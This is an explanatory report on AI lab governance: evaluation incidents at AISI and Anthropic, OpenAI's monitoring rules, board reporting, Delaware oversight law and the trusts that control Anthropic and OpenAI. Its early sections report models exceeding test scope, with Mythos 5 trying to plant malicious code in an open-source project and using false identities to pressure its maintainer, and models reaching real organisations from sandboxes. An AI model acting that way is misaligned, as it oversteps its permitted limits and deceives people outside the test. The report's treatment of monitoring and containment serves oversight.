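The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had deliberately given the models it was testing internet access. Responsibility for this boundary was much clearer, since AISI had designed the test and ran it on its own research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it wanted the models to work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker, and had also disabled the developers' filters against cyber misuse. The models were supposed to attack only a simulated network. OpenAI explained in its own account that AISI's prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but did not specify how the models could use the open internet.

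AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, a model acted against real people or organisations, or otherwise went beyond the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst sequence, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and created false identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm from these actions, but conceded that several had come close to causing it and that preventing it had depended on human vigilance.

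AISI's security team noticed the problem on 28 July, when general monitoring flagged unusual data transfers. The team running the evaluation began checking within minutes, and AISI had stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. Staff plainly knew whom to call, but the activity had begun on 25 July, and nobody had set up live monitoring of the evaluation itself.

AISI had weighed the risk of open internet access for earlier, weaker models and judged it acceptable. It admitted that it had not revisited that judgment quickly enough as models improved. In Irregular's tests, by contrast, apparently nobody had chosen to open the connection. A check before each run would catch an accidental opening, but AISI's set-up would have passed because it was working as intended. AISI needed someone with a duty to reassess the permission for each new model. It now plans to require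 an active justification for internet access and to monitor evaluations in real time.

### What Anthropic changed on 31 August

In its post of 31 August, Anthropic concluded that the July and August incidents reflected "a failure of operational security" as well as problems in the models' behaviour. Operational security here means everyday practice, such as checking that a sandbox is closed before putting a model in it. Anthropic also maintained that its internal security had not contributed to the July incidents. The two statements are compatible, since nobody had broken into the company and the open connection was in someone else's environment. But Anthropic had chosen to run its models there, and it admitted that it had largely relied on the environment's configuration as its only layer of defence.

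In its main change for outsiders, Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. These apply in full wherever the organisation uses its own test environment.

| Matter | Who now has to act |
|---|---|
| Isolation | The tester keeps the sandbox off the internet by default and verifies this before every evaluation |
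| Exceptions | Anthropic and the tester decide together whether they could reliably detect and halt a run with internet access that goes out of bounds |
| The task | The tester confirms that a legitimate solution exists, and states in every prompt what is in and out of scope |
| Supervision | The tester monitors the run continuously; a breach ends the exercise and alerts a human |

These duties would have addressed most of what went wrong at Irregular and at AISI. They are also specific enough to check, unlike a promise to take appropriate care. Anthropic follows the same practices in its own evaluations. It resumed external cyber evaluations on these terms, but on 31 August it was still writing companion rules for partners with access to Mythos 5, which also runs without cyber safeguards.

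Anthropic built an internal classifier that detects attempts to leave a test environment and unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. The company also moved its high-risk cyber tests to stronger isolation and paused the riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks while it built a similar detector for training. Most of that training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were still awaiting human review. Anthropic is still building controls that should stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

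Anthropic did not name an executive who has to confirm that outside testers keep their commitments. The officer reviews major contracts, which might cover some of these arrangements, but reviewing a contract does not check the network itself. A contractor can carry out that check, and probably should if it built the system, but someone at Anthropic still needs to see the result before the model runs. Otherwise, the new rules could fail through the same kind of misunderstanding as the old arrangement. In October, after its August post, the company reported further unintended actions involving real websites.

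Anthropic also relied on outside vendors to vet the roughly 50,000 people who had access to models through its human feedback platforms, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic conceded in its August Risk Report that many of those vendors lacked adequate screening. The failure concerned safeguards against misuse, but here too Anthropic's own promise depended on a check performed by an outside vendor.

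### Review before internal deployment

A model can do harm inside a company before any customer uses it, because employees give agents access to code and computing systems. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report provides for a review before internal deployment, when staff begin to use a model in their own work. The report covers two internal models. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), one is broadly similar to Mythos 5 and Anthropic does not expect to deploy it widely, even internally, while the other is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. A check required only before public release might never apply to the first model.

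Other safeguards apply once employees are using a model. Anthropic puts the most autonomous agents in sandboxes or has classifiers check their actions, and an automated system reviews changes to infrastructure code before they take effect. These safeguards have to stay on after the review ends. Mowshowitz's list of the lapses Anthropic disclosed in the August report includes a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

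A review before internal deployment also comes too late for some risks. Much of the evidence it needs comes from evaluations, which therefore have to take place when the company knows least about what the model will do. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened during evaluations of a kind it regularly runs before release. The evidence can also be misleading. Anthropic admitted that its pre-release testing had given no warning of misalignment this severe, partly because it had never tried a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its scope.

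OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published the day before the company disclosed the Hugging Face incident, describes how limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed failures that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. Approval for internal use is best treated as provisional, and someone needs the authority to withdraw it.

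### What OpenAI monitors

Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the internal use of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning, which it considered the riskiest activities. It did not monitor every training run or other use that gave a model tools, such as code execution. After the incident, it paused much of this activity in its research clusters and let each workload resume only when it was safe. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In mid-August, its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold.

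OpenAI's August rules required monitoring of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools. On 7 August the company determined that Astra, then an upcoming model, might have reached the critical level of cyber capability in its safety framework, so it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models, which would give a research team under pressure a reason to want an exemption.

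The procedure for serious alerts is unusually clear about who acts. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Each team might wait for another to act, but the time limit reduces that risk because pausing is the default, and nobody has to persuade the research team that its own experiment is dangerous.

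By 29 October 2026, when OpenAI published *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, it was monitoring every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, apparently whether or not the model had tools. The system starts with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity, passes suspicious cases through increasingly thorough automated investigation, and ends with a human response. A rule that covers every run above a certain capability level is easier to enforce than one that depends on a researcher's description of the experiment, because an experiment can gain a connection that its designer never mentioned.

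Monitoring starts only once a run is under way. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should also have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI would like this documentation eventually to amount to a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument used in aviation and nuclear power, but calls that standard aspirational. Even a modest version would require someone to explain in writing, before training continues, why the containment boundary should hold.

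## What boards are told and what they decide

Directors learn about safety mostly from documents that managers send them. The influence a document gives them depends on what happens if they read it and do nothing.

Boards receive some reports only for information, because managers have already made the decision or there is nothing to decide yet. Other reports arrive before a plan goes ahead, which gives the board a chance to act, but the plan proceeds unless somebody objects. When the rules require the board's approval, the plan needs a vote in favor to go ahead. This difference matters because a director who would vote against a release may still let it pass if stopping it means calling a meeting, winning over colleagues and overruling the chief executive within a day or two.

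### From implementation reports to Risk Reports

The quarterly reports in version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy were mainly meant to inform the board, but they could prompt directors to act, since a missing containment measure was supposed to stop training. The board also had to approve changes to the policy, and at first this seems to have included changes to the tests. In its notes on version 2.0, Anthropic explained that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance.

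Version 2 replaced the implementation report with two documents about particular models. Anthropic used a Capability Report to argue that a model was far enough below a threshold, and a Safeguards Report to argue that the required protections were in place. If the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) decided to go ahead, they had to share the decision, the report and any feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust "before moving forward". This gave the directors a chance to act, but the policy set no minimum notice, so they might have had very little time.

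In version 3.4, the two executives share their decision "promptly" after approving a Risk Report, and the words "before moving forward" no longer appear. Anthropic has stopped promising to show directors its plans any earlier, though it may well do so.

| Version | What reaches the board | When | If the board does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Implementation report, with deficiencies | Quarterly, or sooner after a substantial failure | Work continues, unless a missing safeguard has already paused it |
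| 2.1 | Capability and Safeguards Reports | After the executives decide, before the company proceeds | The plan goes ahead |
| 2.1 | Updates on noncompliance | Regularly, and promptly if the risk is material | Nothing changes |
| 3.4 | Risk Report | Promptly after the executives approve it | The plan goes ahead, and may already have done so |
| 3.4 | Risk Report that relies heavily on comparison with rivals | Before the company proceeds | The plan stops |
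| 3.4 | Update on staff reports of noncompliance | Quarterly, and promptly if a report proves true and material | Nothing changes |
| All | Proposed change to the policy | Before it takes effect | The old policy remains |

### How a Risk Report reaches the board

A Risk Report covers every model Anthropic offers publicly on a chosen "coverage date", which can be up to 30 days before publication. It also covers internal models that add significantly to the risks from misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend) or from automated research. These include, at a minimum, any model Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

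For each threat, the report gives the test results, the safeguards and how well they work, and the risk that remains. Anthropic must assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. The report must also cover noteworthy departures from the practices described in the previous report, decisions to start using new models internally, and missed goals in the Frontier Safety Roadmap.

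The Next Web reports that Anthropic published its August 2026 report on the 14th, covering the period up to 15 July. The company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the report is 186 pages long and treats misalignment more formally than automated research or chemical and biological weapons.

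Because of the coverage date, a long report does not have to be rewritten every time something happens, but it can also leave out important news. About a week after the August report's coverage date, Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into real organisations. Its policy therefore allowed the report to discuss the break-ins but did not require a complete account.

Anthropic's own experts first write a draft, which colleagues then criticise. When the company tried out this procedure in its *2025 Pilot Risk Report*, an internal Stress-Testing Team criticised the draft. Its members could read the passages that Anthropic removed from the public version and comment on whether removing them was appropriate. Version 3.4 requires internal feedback but doesn't say it must come from a separate team. The feedback appears to be a substantial document. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from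 automated R&D" section* drew on a draft of the internal review of the February 2026 report, along with answers to more than two dozen questions.

Once the chief executive and the officer have approved the report, they send it to the board and the trust, together with the internal feedback. Directors seldom have the expertise to find the weak point in a technical argument themselves, so sending the feedback is probably the best part of the procedure for them. They can at least use an engineer's objection to decide where to look.

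Suppose the drafters conclude that a new model adds little to the danger of biological weapons because its filters stopped almost every attack in testing. A colleague points out that the testers tried only attacks in English. The chief executive and the officer consider this a minor gap and approve the report on Monday. The model goes on sale on Tuesday, and the directors receive the report and the colleague's comment on Wednesday. Everyone has followed version 3.4. If the directors agree with the colleague, they can still order the company to withdraw the model, but that means taking it away from customers. Version 2 would have required the directors to receive the papers before the launch, when the same objection might have delayed it by only a week.

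According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, chief executive Dario Amodei is a director and president Daniela Amodei chairs the board. Dario Amodei therefore approves Risk Reports and also receives them as a board member. The trust elects a majority of the directors, so the executives cannot outvote everyone else, but outside directors who wanted to challenge a release would have to do so in a meeting led by a member of management.

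Rohan Sharma, who works on international AI standards, notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (2026) that the same filing describes a board committee on safety and risk. A committee makes it more likely that a board member reads all 186 pages. Sharma argues that if anyone overrides a safety pause, the company should record who did it and why before the release, and that the chief executive should not be able to proceed first and explain later. This reasoning also applies to ordinary approvals, and Anthropic's usual process lets executives proceed before they explain themselves to the board.

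Sharma would also have the chief financial officer calculate, before the board approves a launch, what a 90-day delay would cost. This is a good idea because directors who first learn the cost when they are already considering a delay will probably conclude that the company cannot afford it.

### When the case depends on rivals' models

The board and the trust have a vote when Anthropic relies heavily on a marginal risk analysis, the argument that its models add relatively little to the danger from its rivals' models.

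Anthropic rejected this argument in version 1.0 of its policy. It measured risk against a world without other advanced AI, and said that a rival's dangerous model would not make a dangerous Anthropic model acceptable. It feared that companies would otherwise race to the bottom. GovAI points out that version 1.0 made a narrow exception for an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2 widened this exception to cover any rival that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Version 3 made the argument a normal part of the process, with extra conditions.

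The report must meet certain conditions if Anthropic finds that AI systems like its own create a high absolute risk across the industry, and if its case for proceeding rests even partly on marginal risk. It must compare the company's models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected the assessment, and set out the benefits of continuing. It must also describe what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the marginal-risk argument plays a "major role" in the decision, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report.

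Suppose a draft report concludes that an Anthropic model could help a well-funded group develop a new biological weapon, and that the filters would probably not stop a determined group. Two competitors already sell models that are nearly as capable. The drafters argue that withholding the model would barely reduce the danger, while releasing it would help researchers develop vaccines. The chief executive and the officer agree. The board then votes for release, but the trust votes against it.

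Under the policy, Anthropic cannot now proceed based on that report. Ideally, it would improve the filters until the case no longer depends on its competitors. But it could also leave the filters alone and rewrite the case so that competitors no longer seem to matter much. The directors and trustees would presumably notice this if they had already seen the first draft, but they would have no earlier draft to compare if Anthropic had written the case this way from the start.

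This argument warrants different treatment from others because every developer can make it about every other developer, and if they all accept it, nobody has to stop. It is also convenient for executives who want to release a model. A second and third body should therefore have to agree, preferably made up of people whose bonuses do not depend on the launch.

But the vote is on a Risk Report, not on a release, and Anthropic may release several models between reports. When a new model is significantly more capable, the company publishes a separate analysis, but the policy gives no procedure for approving it. So it is unclear whether a new model would need a new vote if Anthropic justified it with the same argument about rivals. Sharma also asks who would make sure the company obtains the required approvals. Under the policy this falls to the officer, who oversees its implementation and is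 also one of the two executives who approve the report.

### What the list of deficiencies was for

Directors learned from the implementation report in version 1.0 which promised measures were missing, and they learn from a Risk Report how dangerous the models are. Both reports are useful, and a company could easily provide both.

A board that supervises managers needs to know whether they do what they promised. If Anthropic promises ten safeguards and has nine, a Risk Report might correctly conclude that the risk is low because the other nine compensate. A list of deficiencies would still show the missing safeguard, and if it was still missing three months later, directors would want to know why. Perhaps the team has too few engineers, or product managers keep borrowing them. Neither problem necessarily makes today's models dangerous, but both are good reasons to worry about next year's.

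Risk Reports still keep part of the old list, because they must describe noteworthy changes in safeguards and missed roadmap goals. However, the people who write them decide what is noteworthy, and they measure changes against what the company described last time. If the earlier report didn't mention a safeguard, its absence may not count as a change.

The quarterly updates on noncompliance do not fill this gap, because they concern reports from staff. If everyone on a team knows that a safeguard is late, it may not occur to anyone to report it. Under the broader version 2.1, Anthropic promised to investigate problems that it had "otherwise identified" as well as those that staff reported, and the officer had to notify the board promptly of any noncompliance that posed a material risk. Version 3.4 requires prompt notice to the board when a report turns out to be true and to involve a material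 safety risk. Any sensible officer would also tell the board about a serious lapse discovered without a report, but the text does not expressly require this.

The Next Web reports that, from May 2025 until April 2026, the filters against biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations with Anthropic's models. A quarterly list would not have included this problem if nobody had noticed it. But an officer who had to state each quarter that the filters covered every way of reaching the models might have sent someone to check.

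Anthropic disclosed this lapse itself, in the August Risk Report. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of Risk Reports, but that one changed his mind because it revealed alarming things that he thought Anthropic did not have to disclose. A bare list of deficiencies might also have made the filter lapse easy to miss among minor problems such as late documents and expired passwords. The risk assessment is worth having for that reason, but it would be better with an attached page listing every promised safeguard and whether it was working.

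### Directors' duty of oversight in Delaware

Anthropic's board has a legal duty to keep itself informed, whatever the company's policy requires. Delaware's courts have developed this duty in lawsuits that shareholders brought against directors on behalf of the company.

The leading case, *Caremark* (1996), concerned a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million in penalties and reimbursements over improper payments to doctors. The judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has an adequate system for reporting information to them. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), Delaware's Supreme Court said that directors breach this duty if they completely fail to set up any reporting system, or if they have one but consciously fail to monitor it or act on its warnings. Either breach requires bad faith, so carelessness is not enough, and shareholders rarely win.

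For more than twenty years, almost any reporting system seemed to satisfy the courts. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) changed this. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria bacteria, and three people had died. According to the complaint, managers had received several worrying test results, but the board had no food safety committee, no regular schedule for discussing food safety and no rule requiring managers to report such results. Blue Bell replied that it had followed food regulations and that managers had briefed the board on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit go ahead, reasoning that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, so the board had to make a good-faith effort to monitor it directly.

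The Delaware Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft had killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the directors did not discuss it regularly, and that managers reported on it only occasionally and at their own discretion. They also alleged that the directors treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem. The court allowed claims to proceed over both the lack of a reporting system and the failure to respond to a warning. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid, so no court decided whether they had broken their duty.

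Model safety is surely as central to Anthropic as food safety was to Blue Bell. But Anthropic has a safety committee and a schedule of reports, so a claim that its board has no reporting system would probably fail. A claim that directors ignored a warning seems more plausible. If a Risk Report stated plainly that an important safeguard had failed, and the minutes showed that the directors had moved on to the next item, the report would be evidence against them.

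The harder problem is that the Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary, and oversight claims have mostly succeeded when a company broke the law or neglected safety in a heavily regulated business. After hackers used SolarWinds software to reach the company's customers, shareholders sued its directors for neglecting cybersecurity. The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit in 2022, although the full board had allegedly not discussed cybersecurity for about two years. The judge accepted that cybersecurity was critical to the company, but the directors had not knowingly let it break the law, and poor supervision of a business risk did not amount to bad faith.

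A breach of Anthropic's policy alone would probably look more like SolarWinds than Boeing. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* distinguishes the policy from the company's Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to meet its obligations under California's AI safety law and other regulations. Directors who knowingly tolerated breaches of those obligations would face a much greater risk of liability. The same failure could breach both documents. Investors in a listed company may also be able to sue if it misleads them about its safeguards.

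Even a successful oversight suit comes after the damage, and the money it recovers goes to the company rather than to the people the company harmed. The law is more effective at making boards set up committees and keep minutes than at making them stop a release.

Formal board papers have some extra value because shareholders can use them in lawsuits. The shareholders in the Blue Bell and Boeing cases built their complaints largely from internal records. In 2025, Delaware limited the records that shareholders can normally inspect, but these still include minutes and the materials that directors received in connection with an action they took. Shareholders can therefore obtain a report the board voted on more easily than one that managers sent only for information.

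### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's board could dismiss the chief executive, which is the strongest power a board can have over one. It controlled the company through a nonprofit and had no duty to maximise investors' profits. On 17 November 2023, four of its six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Stokel-Walker recounts that Altman returned four days later and that most of the directors who had removed him then left.

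Helen Toner, one of those directors, said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund. She also said he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could hardly judge how well those processes worked. Altman said he disagreed strongly with her recollection.

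In 2025, the journalist Keach Hagey described two more specific incidents. In late 2022, Altman reportedly told the board that an internal safety panel had approved three additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that the panel had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval. The outside directors heard about the test when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it.

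A chance meeting in a hallway is not a reliable way to inform a director. Toner's request for proof worked much better, but it depended on her suspecting that something was wrong. If OpenAI had required the panel to send its decisions directly to the board, the directors would have seen that two approvals were missing without needing to doubt Altman's word.

The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's new board and reported in March 2024. OpenAI published only a summary. According to the summary, the firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It also found that the directors had moved quickly, without conducting a full inquiry, warning important partners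 or giving Altman a chance to respond.

The review's account and Toner's are largely compatible. Directors can lose trust in a chief executive partly because of what he told them about safety procedures, without believing that any particular product is dangerous. But the review is evidence against the popular story that the board had discovered a frightening new technology and tried to stop it.

Altman's dismissal failed because the directors could not win the support they needed. They gave the public almost no details. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars, offered jobs to Altman and any employees who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors who had voted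 for the dismissal, also signed the letter.

The directors did have evidence. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo about Altman's behaviour, and that most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. But the two executives had assembled this material in secret, and the board apparently felt unable to show it to the staff. The board could much more easily have published a series of routine reports with visible gaps, or put them to Altman.

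Even with better reports, the dismissal might still have been reversed, given how much money the employees stood to lose. Such reports would probably have been more useful a year earlier, when the directors could have taken a smaller step, such as requiring written proof of the panel's approval before each release.

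## Trusts and nonprofit bodies that oversee the company

In an ordinary company, shareholders choose the directors and can be expected to replace one who keeps delaying profitable products. This is reasonable as long as shareholders bear most of the harm from a mistake. But if an AI model caused a catastrophe, most of the victims would own no shares, and the shareholders could lose no more than they had invested.

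Public benefit status solves only part of this problem, because shareholders normally still elect the directors. Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore given the power to choose most or all directors to bodies that shareholders do not control. Anthropic created a trust with no financial stake in the company, while OpenAI left its original nonprofit in charge.

### Anthropic's trust and its one share

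The Long-Term Benefit Trust gets its power from Class T, a special class of stock that Anthropic created in 2023. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trustees would at first elect one of the company's five directors, then two and eventually three. These steps depended on how much time had passed and how much money the company had raised, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The board now has seven seats, and the trust can fill four of them.

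Under Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust can generally remove these four directors as well as elect them. The trust's share carries no economic rights and no vote on general shareholder matters. The trustees hold no equity either, so they should gain nothing if a model sells well.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the filing expressly denies the trustees authority over daily management and strategy. If they thought a planned release was reckless, they could tell the directors. If the directors disagreed, the trustees would have to dismiss some of them, find replacements and hope that the new majority ordered chief executive Dario Amodei to wait. Directors will probably listen to the trustees well before then, because they can lose their seats. But a launch can happen within days, and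 replacing half a board usually takes longer.

The trustees get advance notice of some decisions. The certificate of incorporation (the company's basic legal document) in force before the listing required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, describes the trust as able to block important decisions. For most decisions, it can do so only through the directors.

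Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) gives the trust more direct powers. The company needs the trust's approval for a Risk Report that relies heavily on comparison with rivals. Version 3.2 added regular briefings for the trust, a right to request external review and a role in approving the reviewers. The board can amend the policy, so these powers are less secure than the trust's right to elect directors. However, a board with a majority of trust-elected members might hesitate to weaken them.

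### A majority with an empty seat

The trust has not always used its full power to elect directors. According to loops, in early October 2026 the ordinary shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei to the board, investors with preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi, and the trust had elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. The trust's fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest. Narasimhan had joined in April, so all four of the trust's seats were apparently filled for only about a month.

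The board had six directors during the summer of 2026, when Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into real organisations and published its August Risk Report. If the board split three against three, the chief executive had the deciding vote, unless he had a conflict of interest. Even if the trust's directors had all agreed, they could not have outvoted the others.

They may never have wanted to, and Razavi represented investors rather than management. But the design relies on a majority, and the trustees let that majority lapse for at least four months in an eventful year. A deadline for filling vacancies would prevent this.

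### The trustees

*Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists the four trustees as of October 2026. Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined in July, and Christopher Stubbs, an astrophysicist and former dean of science at Harvard, joined in October. A fifth seat had been vacant since August, when the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer.

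Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

According to the company's filing, the trustees have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems fair, since the first trustees included Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on keeping AI systems under control, and none of the four trustees in October 2026 had a comparable background.

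The current group still has relevant experience. Bernanke has supervised banks that understood their own risks better than he did, which is roughly a trustee's position. Stubbs advises the US government on defence technology as a member of JASON, an independent group of scientists. When he became a trustee, he said that he uses AI in his research every day and has had to confront some of the hard questions it raises as a teacher. People with this experience can recognise an evasive answer, but they will still need specialists to tell them when a confident answer is wrong. The right to request an external review therefore matters more to them than it would have to Christiano.

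### What the share listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced the next day that the offering comprised 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. Ordinary investors received very little control because the company divides votes among five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | General matters, one vote per share |
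| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires it |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
| F | A company formed by the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of all votes |
| T | The trust | Election and removal of four directors |

General matters include electing the three directors the trust does not choose. The founders can therefore fill all three seats if they agree, including the one investors used to fill. Popular AI notes that selling more Class A stock does not dilute the 50.1%. If a majority of the founders cannot agree, their votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders.

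The founders hold 50.1% of the shareholder vote and the trust holds none of it, but the founders and the trust vote on different things. The founders' share does not help them elect the trust's four directors. On paper, the trust's position is about as strong as it was before the listing. The founders' control also protects the trust, because shareholders who found the trustees too cautious could not outvote the founders.

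The founders make the same case for their own control. In a letter accompanying the prospectus, they wrote that Anthropic keeps the option of moving more slowly for the sake of safety, even if that puts it at a competitive disadvantage (Vonk, 2026, *Anthropic goes public*). That promise would be harder to keep if shareholders could dismiss the management. But the founders' control protects Anthropic only from other people's impatience. If the founders themselves became impatient, the trust's directors would be the main check inside the company. Vonk also expects quarterly results to bring a pressure that Anthropic did not face when it chose its own reporting schedule.

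The listing also affects who helps find directors. Because the trust controls most board seats, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some of its rules. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, found that Anthropic uses this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominations and governance committee, which would otherwise have to be independent. It seems odd that a rule based on the trust's control lets the company's president sit on that committee. The board's safety and risk committee, however, consists of Narasimhan and Liddell, who both owe their seats to the trust.

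### How the arrangement can be changed

Anthropic called the trust an experiment in 2023 and allowed a large enough supermajority of shareholders to change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority rose as the trust gained more seats. According to loops, the certificate in force before the listing contained no such provision. Converting the Class T stock into ordinary shares required the trust's agreement as well as supermajorities of several other classes. loops concluded that any way to dismantle the trust had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

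Stokel-Walker writes that changing the structure Anthropic adopted for the listing takes substantial agreement among several parties. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Both can be true, since an outside investor would find the trust very hard to remove, but insiders could remove it if enough of them agreed.

A trust that wanted to delay the company's most valuable model could not count on employees to support it. Employees work with the founders, and many own shares. In 2023, OpenAI's staff, many of whom had money at stake, sided with Sam Altman against the board. Anthropic's employees might behave differently, since some joined because of its safety commitments.

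The founders' votes pass to the ordinary shareholders once fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds the Class F share. The board will then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms, so a hostile buyer could not replace all the directors at once. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point on. Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the Class T share. Directors would still have to follow the rules on the company's public benefit purpose even if someone indifferent to it acquired the share, but without the trust, nobody independent would choose the directors who interpret that purpose.

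### OpenAI's nonprofit and its agreement with California

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later added a commercial company underneath it. In 2024 it planned to end the nonprofit's control of the company. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could object, because they supervise charities on behalf of the people those charities are meant to help. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". After pressure from both states, OpenAI kept the nonprofit in control and turned the company into a public benefit corporation.

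The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (signed October 2025), only the Foundation's board can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The Foundation keeps these rights as long as it holds a special class of stock, which it can lose only by choosing to give it up. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, to sell most of its assets or to create other shares that vote for directors.

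The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has more direct authority over models. It oversees OpenAI's safety and security practices in development and deployment. It can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model meets the company's own standards for release. OpenAI also promised a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. If that contract works as promised, executives need the committee's explicit agreement to go ahead.

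On safety questions, OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not the financial interests of shareholders. Anthropic's directors have no equivalent rule and must balance shareholders' interests against the public benefit even when the question is whether a model is safe.

Under the memorandum, OpenAI must notify California's attorney general before making material changes to the committee's authority, and at least 21 days before the Foundation agrees to give up its right to appoint directors. A court in San Francisco would hear any dispute, and the memorandum can be ended only if both sides consent in writing. Anthropic has no such agreement with a public official about its trust.

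Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of critics of the restructuring, complains that OpenAI has not published the contract or explained what it counts as a safety and security decision. The group also wants OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's rights will survive a share listing, which the company is reportedly planning for 2027 or sooner. The memorandum should protect those rights unless the Foundation agrees to give them up, but most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so it might be easy to persuade.

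### Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). He belongs to the Foundation's board but cannot serve as a director of the company. Under the memorandum, he can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees. He also receives the information its directors regularly get, plus anything else they receive about safety and security.

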